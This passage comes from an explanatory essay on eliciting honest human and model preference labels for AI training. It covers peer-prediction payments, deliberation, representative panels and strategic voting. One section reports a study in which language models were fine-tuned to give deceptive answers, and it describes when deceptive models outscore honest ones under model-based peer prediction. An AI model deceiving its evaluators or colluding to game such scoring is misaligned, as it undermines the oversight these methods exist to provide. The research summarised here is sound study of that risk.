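Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's estimates of that share. The sum runs over all possible answers m, p_m is the person's own estimate for answer m, and α is a positive number the developer chooses. The sum is a proper scoring rule for the estimates, equal to zero when they are exactly right and negative otherwise. The term before it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

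For one of the less popular poems, readers who like it estimate that 78% will like it and readers who dislike it estimate 66%. If everyone is honest, the term for the answer itself works out as follows:

| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of the estimates | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 60% | 73% | −0.20 |
| Dislike | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |

For one of the popular poems, "like" would score +0.16 and "dislike" −0.83. Readers don't know which kind of poem they have, so they have to average over both. A reader who dislikes the poem expects +0.17 for saying so and −0.12 for lying. A reader who likes it expects +0.02 for honesty and −0.33 for lying. Honest answers have the higher expected score because people who hold an opinion give higher estimates of its popularity than people who don't. Each person should therefore expect that others will tend to underestimate how common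 that person's opinion is.

Prelec's guarantee assumes that people start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and Gao and colleagues note that it also requires an infinite number of people. Witkowski and Parkes later devised a version that works with as few as three people when there are two possible answers. It shifts a second person's estimate up or down according to the annotator's answer, then scores the result as a forecast of a third person's answer. Both versions ask annotators for an estimate as well as a preference, which adds work to every comparison.

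Dasgupta and Ghosh removed the estimates in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013). They were concerned with effort, which partly determines accuracy but which the developer can't observe. Their method compares annotators across several tasks. An annotator earns 1 point for matching a peer on the same poem and loses 1 point if that answer matches the peer's answer on a different poem.

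If a reader dislikes a poem, there is a 34% chance that another reader dislikes it too, but only a 25% chance that the other reader dislikes a different poem. Reporting the dislike therefore gains the reader 0.09 points on average, while saying "like" loses 0.09. If everyone always says "like", the bonus and the penalty cancel and everyone scores zero. Across all readers, honest answers average 0.045 points per poem. At 10 cents a point, careful reading would earn about half a cent more per poem than random clicking, so the payment would have to be much larger to cover the time it takes.

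According to *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022), this method assumes that the tasks look alike in advance, that people's opinions are positively correlated, and that each person uses the same strategy on every task. The method then has three kinds of equilibrium: everyone is honest, everyone reports the opposite of what they think, or everyone ignores the poems. Reversing every answer pays exactly as much as honesty, although a developer who knows that most readers like most poems could spot it.

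Real annotators may change their behaviour as they learn what earns them more. Feng and colleagues proved that two annotators who favour whatever has earned them most so far will, under certain conditions, end up either both honest or both reversing their answers. They also proved that this outcome isn't guaranteed under the weaker condition that each annotator does as well in the long run as any fixed strategy would have done. Two such annotators can still settle on reports that ignore the poems.

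### A payment built for comparisons

Preference labels are comparisons, which are related to one another in ways that separate tasks are not. Someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this pattern to design a payment that needs only one comparison from each annotator and no estimates.

Suppose annotator i compares A with B. The developer finds a third answer, C, and two other annotators. Annotator j has compared C with B, and annotator k has compared C with A. Write s = +1 if an annotator prefers the first answer in their pair and s = −1 if they prefer the second. The developer pays annotator i

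s_i s_j − s_i s_k

This is a bonus for matching j and a penalty for matching k. If i prefers A to B, that suggests A is good and B is bad. Annotator j, who compares C with B, is then more likely to choose C than annotator k, who compares C with A.

In the simplest case, all annotators share one ranking of the three answers, all six rankings are equally likely in advance, and nobody makes mistakes. An annotator who prefers A to B can rule out three of the rankings. These remain:

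| Shared ranking, best first | s_j (C against B) | s_k (C against A) | Payment for truthfully choosing A | Payment for falsely choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| C, A, B | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The truth earns 2/3 on average and lying earns −2/3. The annotator doesn't need to know anything about C.

Real annotators don't agree perfectly, so the theorem in *Carrot and Stick* allows for noise. It treats comparisons as random draws that are independent given something all annotators share, such as a ranking or a set of quality scores. The draws must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if annotators usually prefer A to B and usually prefer B to C, they prefer A to C with a higher probability than either of those preferences. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition. The theorem also requires that nobody can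 name a likely favourite before looking at the items.

Under these assumptions, Chen, Feng and Yu proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who departs from it alone expects to earn less. They also proved that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their judgments, which pays the same. If everyone ignores the answers, they earn nothing on average.

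The proof needs only one consequence of transitivity, that j is more likely than k to agree with i, whichever answer i prefers. The researchers proved that no substantially different payment makes honesty the best policy in every case where this holds. A weaker form of transitivity isn't enough. In their example, annotators choose the better of two neighbours in the ranking 90% of the time but choose the top answer over the bottom one only 60% of the time, and honesty loses about 0.21 per comparison.

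To use the payment, a developer needs at least three answers to each prompt and annotators to compare the answers in the related pairs. Adding the missing pairs to an existing set of comparisons makes the set at most six times larger.

#### The sushi and music tests

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on a dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They started with 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had taken more than 300 seconds over their rankings. They chose a narrow group to avoid serious violations of transitivity. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two peers at random, calculated her payment for an honest comparison, and averaged the results of 100 such draws.

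About 76% of the women had a positive average payment, compared with about half when the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones. The narrow selection did not matter much, since 79% of all 5,000 people had a positive average. The mean payment was 0.14 in both groups, about a fifth of the 2/3 that perfect agreement would produce.

The other test used friendships and listening records from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. It didn't involve comparisons, so it used another version of the payment, with a bonus for matching a friend and a penalty for matching someone who isn't a friend. Honest reports of whether a user listened to Lady Gaga earned 0.37 on average, and random ones earned almost nothing. For the Beatles, honest reports averaged only 0.14. The method worked less well for artists with few listeners.

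Both tests calculated payments from existing data without paying anyone. They show that honesty would have paid better than random answers, but not how people would have responded to the payment. A more tempting lie would be to report the popular preference, as a person who dislikes fatty tuna could do if they know that most people love it. Neither test covered that strategy. About a fifth of the 5,000 people would have earned nothing or lost money on average by being honest. Some of this was bad luck, since each average covered only 100 draws, but some of these people probably had unusual tastes.

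### When annotators fall into two camps

Now suppose the annotators have split into two camps with opposite rankings. Everyone in one camp ranks the answers A, C, B, for example, and everyone in the other ranks them B, C, A. An annotator knows that a share p of her peers belongs to her camp. A peer from her own camp answers as the shared ranking would predict, and a peer from the other camp gives the opposite answer. If she doesn't yet know where C falls in her camp's ranking, the truth earns her on average

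(2p − 1) × 2/3

If everyone is in her camp, this is the same 2/3 as before. At p = 0.5 it is zero, so she has no reason to read the answers. At p = 0.3 she loses 0.27 by telling the truth and earns 0.27 by lying. She would then have an incentive to report the other camp's preference, and the developer would see more agreement than there is.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because in its setting she doesn't know which camp she is in. Suppose she knows only that the camps hold 70% and 30% of annotators. Her own preference is then evidence about what the majority prefers, and she has a 70% chance of being in the majority. By telling the truth, she earns 0.27 if she is in the majority and loses 0.27 if she isn't, for an average gain of 0.11. Telling the truth is still her best strategy, and an appendix to *Carrot and Stick* confirms this for a ranking model with the same kind of disagreement.

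The theorem therefore depends on annotators knowing little about how their tastes compare with other people's. Chen, Feng and Yu consider this assumption reasonable for the quality of language models' answers but not for political opinions or other polarized questions. In their example of a phone survey, people who want the newest technology might gain by misreporting their preferences if their peers mostly want something cheap and stable. But annotators who prefer prose to lists may well also know that they are in the minority.

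The truth serum only partly solves this problem. If everyone knows that 30% of annotators prefer B, they all estimate 30%, and the share who choose B is also 30%. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 1 for both answers, so both score zero. An annotator who prefers B no longer loses by saying so, but she would score the same by clicking at random.

An annotator can also score higher by lying when other annotators wrongly predict how people will answer. If the others expect half of annotators to prefer B when only 30% do, B scores −0.51 and the other answer scores +0.34. Prelec's guarantee doesn't cover an annotator who knows the prediction is wrong, because it assumes that people with the same opinion make the same estimates.

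#### Comparing annotators with themselves

Another way to avoid penalizing a minority is to leave peers out altogether. Liu, Wang and colleagues do this with their consistency check, which they call self-consistency monitoring. The developer shows an annotator some of the same pairs twice and counts how often the two labels match. In their model, an annotator reads a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance of a match is

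1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds. With δ = 0.1, an annotator who reads everything gives the same label 95% of the time and one who reads nothing does so 50% of the time. On questions of taste, an expert check would barely tell those two annotators apart.

The researchers also estimated how many expert checks per annotator a developer would need on real data. On three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checks, because most pairs were close calls. They point out that a company able to afford that many checks could hire the experts to annotate instead.

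A self-consistency check doesn't depend on which camp an annotator belongs to, but it assumes that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either will be perfectly consistent. The check can also mistake an attentive annotator for a careless one if they have no settled preference between the answers.

### Bonuses with a cutoff, and rankings

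The guarantees so far apply to average payments, but many companies pay a bonus or offer more work only to people whose scores exceed a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues show that such a cutoff can remove the incentive to be honest. One of their examples is the peer truth serum, which gives more points for matching on a rarer answer. In the poem example, a match on "like" would earn 1/0.75, or about 1.33 points, and a match on "dislike" 1/0.25, or 4 points.

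Honest readers earn 1.12 points per poem on average. Someone who says "dislike" every time averages 1 point but has a 25% chance of earning 4, compared with 8.5% for an honest reader. An annotator who needs the top score on a poem to get a bonus therefore has a better chance if they say "dislike" regardless of their opinion.

Zhang and colleagues look for payments with a stronger property, stochastic dominance, which means that an honest annotator is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any cutoff the developer sets. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, as with cautious forecasters, has this property whenever the original payment rewards honesty on average. But the lottery adds so much luck that the final score is a poor measure of how carefully the annotator worked. Splitting the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each and averaging the results recovers some of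 that information.

For questions with two possible answers, they propose enforced agreement. The developer decides in advance how many of each answer to count. If it counts 50 likes in 100 poems and an annotator reports 70, the developer changes 20 of the likes at random to "dislike" before scoring the annotator for agreement with a peer. Annotators then gain nothing by reporting the popular answer more often. The method requires people who hold an opinion to be more likely than others to be paired with a peer who shares it, so it fails for someone who knows she is in the minority.

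Rankings make it possible to reward agreement directly. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues have annotators rank several answers. An annotator gains a point for each pair of answers that a peer puts in the same order and loses a point for each pair the peer orders the opposite way. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1.

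Paying for agreement failed with the poems because readers knew that most people like most poems. When two answers look equally promising in advance, an annotator has no popular choice to report instead of their own judgment. The researchers assume that, for any pair, a peer is more likely to agree with an annotator than to disagree, even given everything the annotator knows. They proved that honest rankings then have the stochastic dominance property. The new method allows annotators to differ in accuracy, which *Carrot and Stick* doesn't, but it needs at least two people to judge the same pair.

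Annotators could still collude by always ranking the answers in the order they appear on screen. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers separately for each annotator, and perhaps rephrasing them. They proved that if annotators can't coordinate on the answers' labels, no strategy pays more than honest reporting, and the only one that pays the same is for everyone to report the reverse of their preferences. In tests on simulated data and the sushi rankings, this payment also tracked the quality of people's reports better than the other methods they tried. However, the assumption about peers doesn't hold when annotators fall into known camps. An annotator with 30% of peers in her camp expects to lose 0.4 points on every pair she reports honestly.

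### Shortcuts that everyone can see

Shuffling hides the order of the answers but not their length. Most peer prediction theory assumes that annotators learn only their own considered opinion of each item. Gao and colleagues object that people can also notice features that take no effort to see. Students grading one another's essays can see the length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If everyone grades by such a feature, they will agree more than careful readers do.

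Suppose careful annotators agree on 60% of pairs, and the two answers in a pair are equally likely to be preferred and equally likely to be longer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, a careful annotator earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 points. If everyone instead picks the longer answer, they always agree and each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The payment in *Carrot and Stick* has the same weakness. Lengths form a perfect shared ranking, so annotators who choose by length earn the full 2/3, compared with 0.14 for those who give honest opinions about sushi.

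Gao and colleagues proved that a payment that depends only on annotators' reports, and doesn't require knowing how opinions are distributed, can't guarantee that honesty always pays best when annotators share an easy cue. They cite several experiments in which participants reported honestly and one in which participants colluded on uninformative answers.

A developer could discourage shortcuts by comparing some reports with those of a trusted evaluator and using peer prediction for the rest. Gao and colleagues found that it is usually better to drop peer prediction and pay a flat amount for the unchecked reports. For every applicable method they knew of, this reduced the number of checks needed to keep annotators honest. It also strengthened the incentive, because each annotator then does best by being honest whatever the others do. A large university class had already used this system successfully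 for peer grading for three years.

A calculation shows why peer prediction can increase the number of checks a developer needs. Suppose an annotator needs 1 cent of extra pay to make careful reading worth the effort, and a report earns 10 cents if the developer checks it and it matches the trusted evaluator's. Careful annotators match the evaluator 90% of the time, and those who judge by length match 50% of the time. If unchecked reports earn flat pay, careful reading adds an average of 4 cents to the pay for each checked report, so checking 25% of reports is enough to cover the effort.

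Now suppose unchecked reports earn 10 cents for matching a peer. Annotators who go by length always match one another, while careful ones match 82% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Because this payment makes going by length more attractive, the developer would have to check about 48% of reports before everyone earned as much by reading as by going by length.

This is a strong argument against using peer prediction for checkable judgments, since a developer can usually verify some of them. It is weaker for questions of taste, because the result depends on a trusted evaluator who can observe the quality the developer wants to measure, and an expert's choice between two poems is only another opinion. Peer prediction is therefore most useful for questions of taste, though its assumptions are also hardest to check there.

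### Peer prediction with models

Language models can also take the place of the people. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict what other participants say. For each answer A_s, they pick another participant's answer A_t and ask a separate model, which they call the expert, how likely A_t is. The score is

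log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)

summed over all participants and experts. If reading A_s raises the probability of A_t from 1% to 4%, for example, the score is log 4, or 1.39. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, because it only has to make use of their answers and doesn't have to judge them.

When all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues extended this to models with different beliefs. If the participants and experts come from the same population and there are enough of them, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, because a lie that would fool one expert is unlikely to fool them all. The more their beliefs differ, the more participants and experts are needed. Neither result rules out collusion.

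They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore that accuracy using DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. The DPO training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

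The method was less reliable when at least half of the participating models were deceptive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when they made up two or more of a group of four. A smaller expert gave better results, although they were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in science and mathematics because models' background beliefs differ less in those subjects. If so, it should resist deception least well on questions of value, where such differences are common.

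#### Labels that predict one another

A related method looks for agreement within a single model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset without any human labels. They search for the set of labels that maximizes

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, they hide each label in turn and compute the probability the model assigns to it, given all the others as examples. They then add up the logarithms of these probabilities. Penalizing contradictions prevents trivial solutions, such as labelling every answer as correct. When the labels are preferences, it is a contradiction to label A better than B and also B better than A.

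The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that improves the total. Early on, it also keeps some changes that don't, so that it is less likely to get stuck.

On tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the true labels. On Alpaca, a set of paired answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, they did better than models trained on ordinary human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used 5,000 pairs labelled this way to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding.

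Of these results, the Alpaca one comes closest to a test on values, but its answer key was the majority vote of four people. Matching it shows that the model could recover a widely shared view. The chat and safety scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they too measure agreement with an existing standard.

Another experiment tested a preference that isn't widely shared. The researchers imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and built pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun". They asked the model which poem was better without telling it about this taste. Its labels matched the imagined person's preferences no better than chance. Making the labels more consistent could not have revealed the taste, because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with how the model rates poems.

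The values in such labels come from the model's training text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly calls the full training pipeline for this family of methods semi-supervised, even though the search for consistent labels uses no supervision. When judgments can be checked, a developer can test whether the model's most consistent view is correct. For values, a consistent view may be that of one camp, and consistency doesn't settle whether a developer should adopt it.

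Most of the evidence on models comes from questions with known answers. Qiu and colleagues used only such questions, including some in the humanities, so they could compare peer prediction scores with accuracy. Even a perfect result on these questions wouldn't show that peer prediction brings out honest reports of values, because people with different values may lack the common reason to agree that knowing the same fact provides. The sushi and music data concern taste, but nobody in those tests had to choose between an honest answer and a better-paid one.

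A direct test would need evidence of people's preferences from outside the survey, such as which style of answer they choose for their own use over several weeks. Researchers could pay one group a flat fee and another by peer prediction, then count how often each group's reports match those choices. They would need to count people with common and uncommon tastes separately, because the overall match rate could rise even if peer prediction led people with uncommon tastes to hide them.

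## Deliberation and representative panels for value judgments

Even a perfect payment scheme would only get annotators to report their views honestly. If they all say truthfully whether a joke about old people offends them, some will still have decided in three seconds, some won't know who told the joke, and some, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, will have no settled opinion to report. Their honesty also wouldn't justify letting these particular people decide which jokes a model tells everyone else.

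Deliberation can help with hasty and ill-informed judgments, because people exchange reasons before they give or revise their answers. It does not settle who should decide, since an unrepresentative group can also have a thoughtful discussion. Developers can approach that problem by recruiting a panel that represents a population, which might give annotators the authority that Coyne describes. A representative survey can still collect thoughtless answers, so a developer may need both deliberation and a representative panel.

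### From a first judgment to a recorded disagreement

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowdworkers classify short texts in four stages:

1. Each worker labelled a text alone, gave a confidence level, highlighted the evidence and predicted how many others would agree.
2. The system put workers into groups of three, with one dissenter in each, and they explained their labels in a text chat.
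3. After a second round of discussion, each worker privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable".
4. Workers saw one another's final answers and wrote down why the disagreement had or hadn't ended.

The researchers also gave other tasks to workers with few disputes to discuss, so that nobody could finish early by pretending to agree with everyone.

The record of what remains in dispute can be as useful as the new labels. In the earlier example about opening a lock, Ben and Carol both called the answer harmful, Ben because he expected more burglaries than Anna did and Carol because she gave each one more weight. Suppose the three discuss it, and crime figures convince Ben that Anna's estimate is right. He changes his label, so two of the three now call the answer acceptable. Carol still disagrees, but all three now expect the same number of burglaries, so the group can record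 that the remaining dispute is about how bad each one is.

Carol might also lower that weight after Anna describes being locked out in January with a baby. Crime figures could not show whether the change was an improvement.

### Discussing questions with and without answers

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can measure whether discussion improves accuracy. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, paired crowdworkers who disagreed on an answer and let them argue by chat. In one task, workers applied five written rules to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. Discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for an earlier system that showed each worker a counterargument written in advance. In a word-association game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The researchers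 had trained and tested these workers first, so ordinary annotators might gain less.

Discussion can succeed where voting fails because one person who has found the evidence can show it to the rest. In the earlier example, each annotator has a 20% chance of noticing the 6-gram error, and only 20% of those who miss it pick the correct, hedged answer. The last column below assumes that anyone who notices the error opens the leaflet and convinces the group, and that the group votes on style if nobody notices.

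| Group size | Majority is right after a vote alone | Majority is right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 30% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 69% |
| 11 | 17% | 92% |

These figures are a best case, because real groups won't always listen to the person with the leaflet. But they show why adding people can improve a discussion even when it would make a vote worse.

Schaekermann and colleagues compared two tasks. One had a known answer, much like the task about where people had lived, and the other was judging whether a text was sarcastic. They also found that discussion could improve accuracy. Whether a group resolved a case depended on why and how much its members had disagreed, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

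When a question has no correct answer, researchers can measure only whether people come to agree more. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people to rate how similar two words were and how toxic online comments were. New groups then discussed the most disputed tenth of the items and wrote guidelines for them. These guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% on word similarity but only 11.2% on toxicity. Neither task has an answer key, but toxicity ratings depend more on people's values, so one would expect the smaller reduction.

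Chen and Zhang also tried supplying missing context, which made the most ambiguous tenth of items about a quarter less ambiguous for toxicity and a fifth less for word similarity. But when they added context to every item, disagreement rose by 2.1% on word similarity and 3.5% on toxicity. The increases are small, but they fit the idea that people who understand a comment better sometimes find that they disagree about it. The results also suggest reserving discussion for items where annotators are sure of their own judgments and still differ.

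### Statements that a group can accept

A developer who wants a group's considered view also needs a way to write it down. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator for this purpose at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK.

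Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but never spoke to one another directly. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined these predictions in a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Participants ranked them, wrote critiques of the winner, and then ranked revised versions.

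In 75 groups, a participant also acted as a mediator and earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. These mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. Critiques helped, since people preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, they also preferred revisions that used their critiques over revisions that didn't.

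Opinions also converged. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about 8 percentage points, roughly equivalent to 4 in every 100 people changing sides. In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and the gap didn't change. Human mediators seemed to produce similar convergence in the rounds they won, so the procedure may explain the convergence more than the AI does.

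Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The assembly discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

The assembly had no expert testimony, and the mediator doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group believed that 6 grams of paracetamol was safe, the mediator could write a clear, popular statement that was wrong. A developer should therefore settle the facts first. The researchers trained the mediator on people's rankings, but they didn't train a chatbot on the statements it wrote, so the experiments don't show how such a chatbot would behave.

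Critics also question whether agreement should be the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is a precondition for good discussion rather than its goal. According to the same paper, critics commonly argue that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents them, and that approval ratings don't show whether they can. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of an unresolved disagreement. This reply works for a written statement, but less well if a developer then reduces the statement to a single chosen answer.

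### Training a model on principles from the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model on public input. They started from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles and developers train a model on those choices. The public's value judgments therefore enter the training as principles instead of as labels on individual pairs of answers.

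The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast about 38 votes each on average. They couldn't reply to one another, so the process was more like a survey that respondents helped write than a discussion.

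Polis sorted voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

They added statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in each group. A statement with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.665 and be left out.

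*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula does require more than a majority, and it stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it protects only the groups that Polis finds. A religious minority whose members were split between the two groups could lose on every principle it cared about.

Huang, Liao and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including human feedback on helpfulness. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When raters compared how harmful the models were, the scores differed by 22 points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels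 this score both "harmfulness" and "harmlessness", so it isn't clear which model was less harmful.

The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity than Anthropic's did. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's principles explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, the public model seemed to decline more often. The public had asked for an impartial model, and this model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of opinion in every US political group. A panel's view of how a model should behave can therefore differ a good deal from its members' views on the issues.

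The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and they wrote many of their prompts to bring out differences. The moon-landing answer is one example and doesn't show how often the models differed.

### Asking which value is wiser

Principles that nearly everyone accepts are often too vague to guide a model. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give examples from the public process, including "The AI should be fun." They tried to get more precise answers from 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered one of three questions to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one came from the parent of a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and one was about weapons used in the January 6 riot.

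GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" for the participant to edit. A card might say to look for people with more life experience who could help the girl gain perspective. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

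Next, participants read short stories in which somebody moved from one card's value to another's, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. This produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers then identified the leading values using PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that also score highly.

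This method can give weight to relevant experience without choosing experts in advance. Among women who had considered or had an abortion, the most common value card was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgments came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a direct vote. Of all participants, 89% thought their own value's final position was fair.

The stories are a weakness because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so agreement may partly reflect good storytelling. Telling half of the participants the story in reverse would help measure this effect. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model. They describe ways to train a chatbot on the graph but report no results from doing so. It is not yet known whether users would prefer such a chatbot, or whether the cards would guide it better than ordinary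 principles.

### Preparing people to disagree

A newer trial used AI before the discussion instead of during it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 people in the US, divided into 391 groups of three. Groups discussed work requirements for Medicaid, federal funding for public broadcasting, or police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without help, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

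The researchers scored each discussion on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so the average chatbot group scored higher than about 62% of the video groups. Chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected unaided. The benefit came mainly from groups whose members disagreed at the start. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents.

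The same language model ran the reflection sessions and scored the discussions. Another model and a human check of 108 messages supported its scores, but human scores for whole discussions would be stronger evidence. The study measured the quality of the discussions, not of the resulting judgments, and it didn't train a model on those judgments. Developers could still add seven minutes of preparation to a panel easily, since participants don't have to be online together for it.

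### Who sits on the panel

A panel made up entirely of pharmacists would be fine for judging a paracetamol dose, because the developer wants people who will get it right. Pharmacists have no special claim to decide whether a joke about old people is acceptable, so for that question the developer has to name the population whose values should count and then recruit people who resemble it.

Quality control can make a panel less representative by removing people with unusual views. Even a filter for consistency changed nearly a fifth of the harm verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues examined.

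*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) recommends using survey methods, including recruitment quotas for different groups and weights to correct for any imbalance. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of a population but only 5% of a panel, and 80% of them find a joke offensive, compared with 45% of everyone else. Weighting raises the share who find the joke offensive from 47% to 52%, turning a minority into a majority. But weighting assumes that the older people who joined an online panel think like those who didn't.

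The choice of population can matter even more. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians chose between keeping privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups, and treating everyone equally. Nationally, respondents split 49% to 48%, but 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A developer could get a clear majority for either answer by recruiting from only one of these two groups.

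PRISM and Community Alignment are preference datasets meant to capture this kind of variety. PRISM links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to information about who they are. It averages 20 people per country, and a random sample of that size can easily misestimate the share of a country's people who hold a view by 20 percentage points. PRISM's larger UK and US samples give better estimates for those two countries. Community Alignment concentrates on five countries, and its deliberately varied answers give people with unusual tastes a better chance of finding one they like. Both datasets record people's initial judgments without discussion, which a developer could compare with the judgments of a similar panel after discussion.

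Xu and colleagues also want developers to publish each annotator's labels instead of only the average. If a model has to behave in one way, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a single ruling but also publish dissenting opinions.

### Exaggeration and strategic votes

People on a panel may care how the model behaves, which gives them a reason to misreport their views. Peer prediction doesn't remove that reason, because its guarantees assume that annotators care only about their pay.

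Suppose 100 people vote on what a chatbot should do when a user asks whether abortion is wrong. Forty-five want it to decline to answer and 35 want it to lay out the arguments. The other 20 want it to give an opinion, but would rather it lay out the arguments than decline. If everyone votes honestly and the option with the most votes wins, the chatbot declines. The 20 can get a result they prefer by voting for the arguments, which would then win 55 to 45.

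Changing the voting rule cannot, in general, remove the incentive to vote dishonestly. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, covers rules that use people's rankings to choose one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, every such rule either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their ranking.

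There are exceptions. With two options, nobody gains by voting against the one they prefer. Honesty can also be safe when the options lie on a scale and everyone wants a result as close as possible to their own ideal. Suppose five people want a chatbot's warmth set at 20, 40, 50, 70 and 80 out of 100. If the developer uses the average, 52, the person who wants 80 can raise it to 56 by reporting 100. If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 50 however much that person exaggerates.

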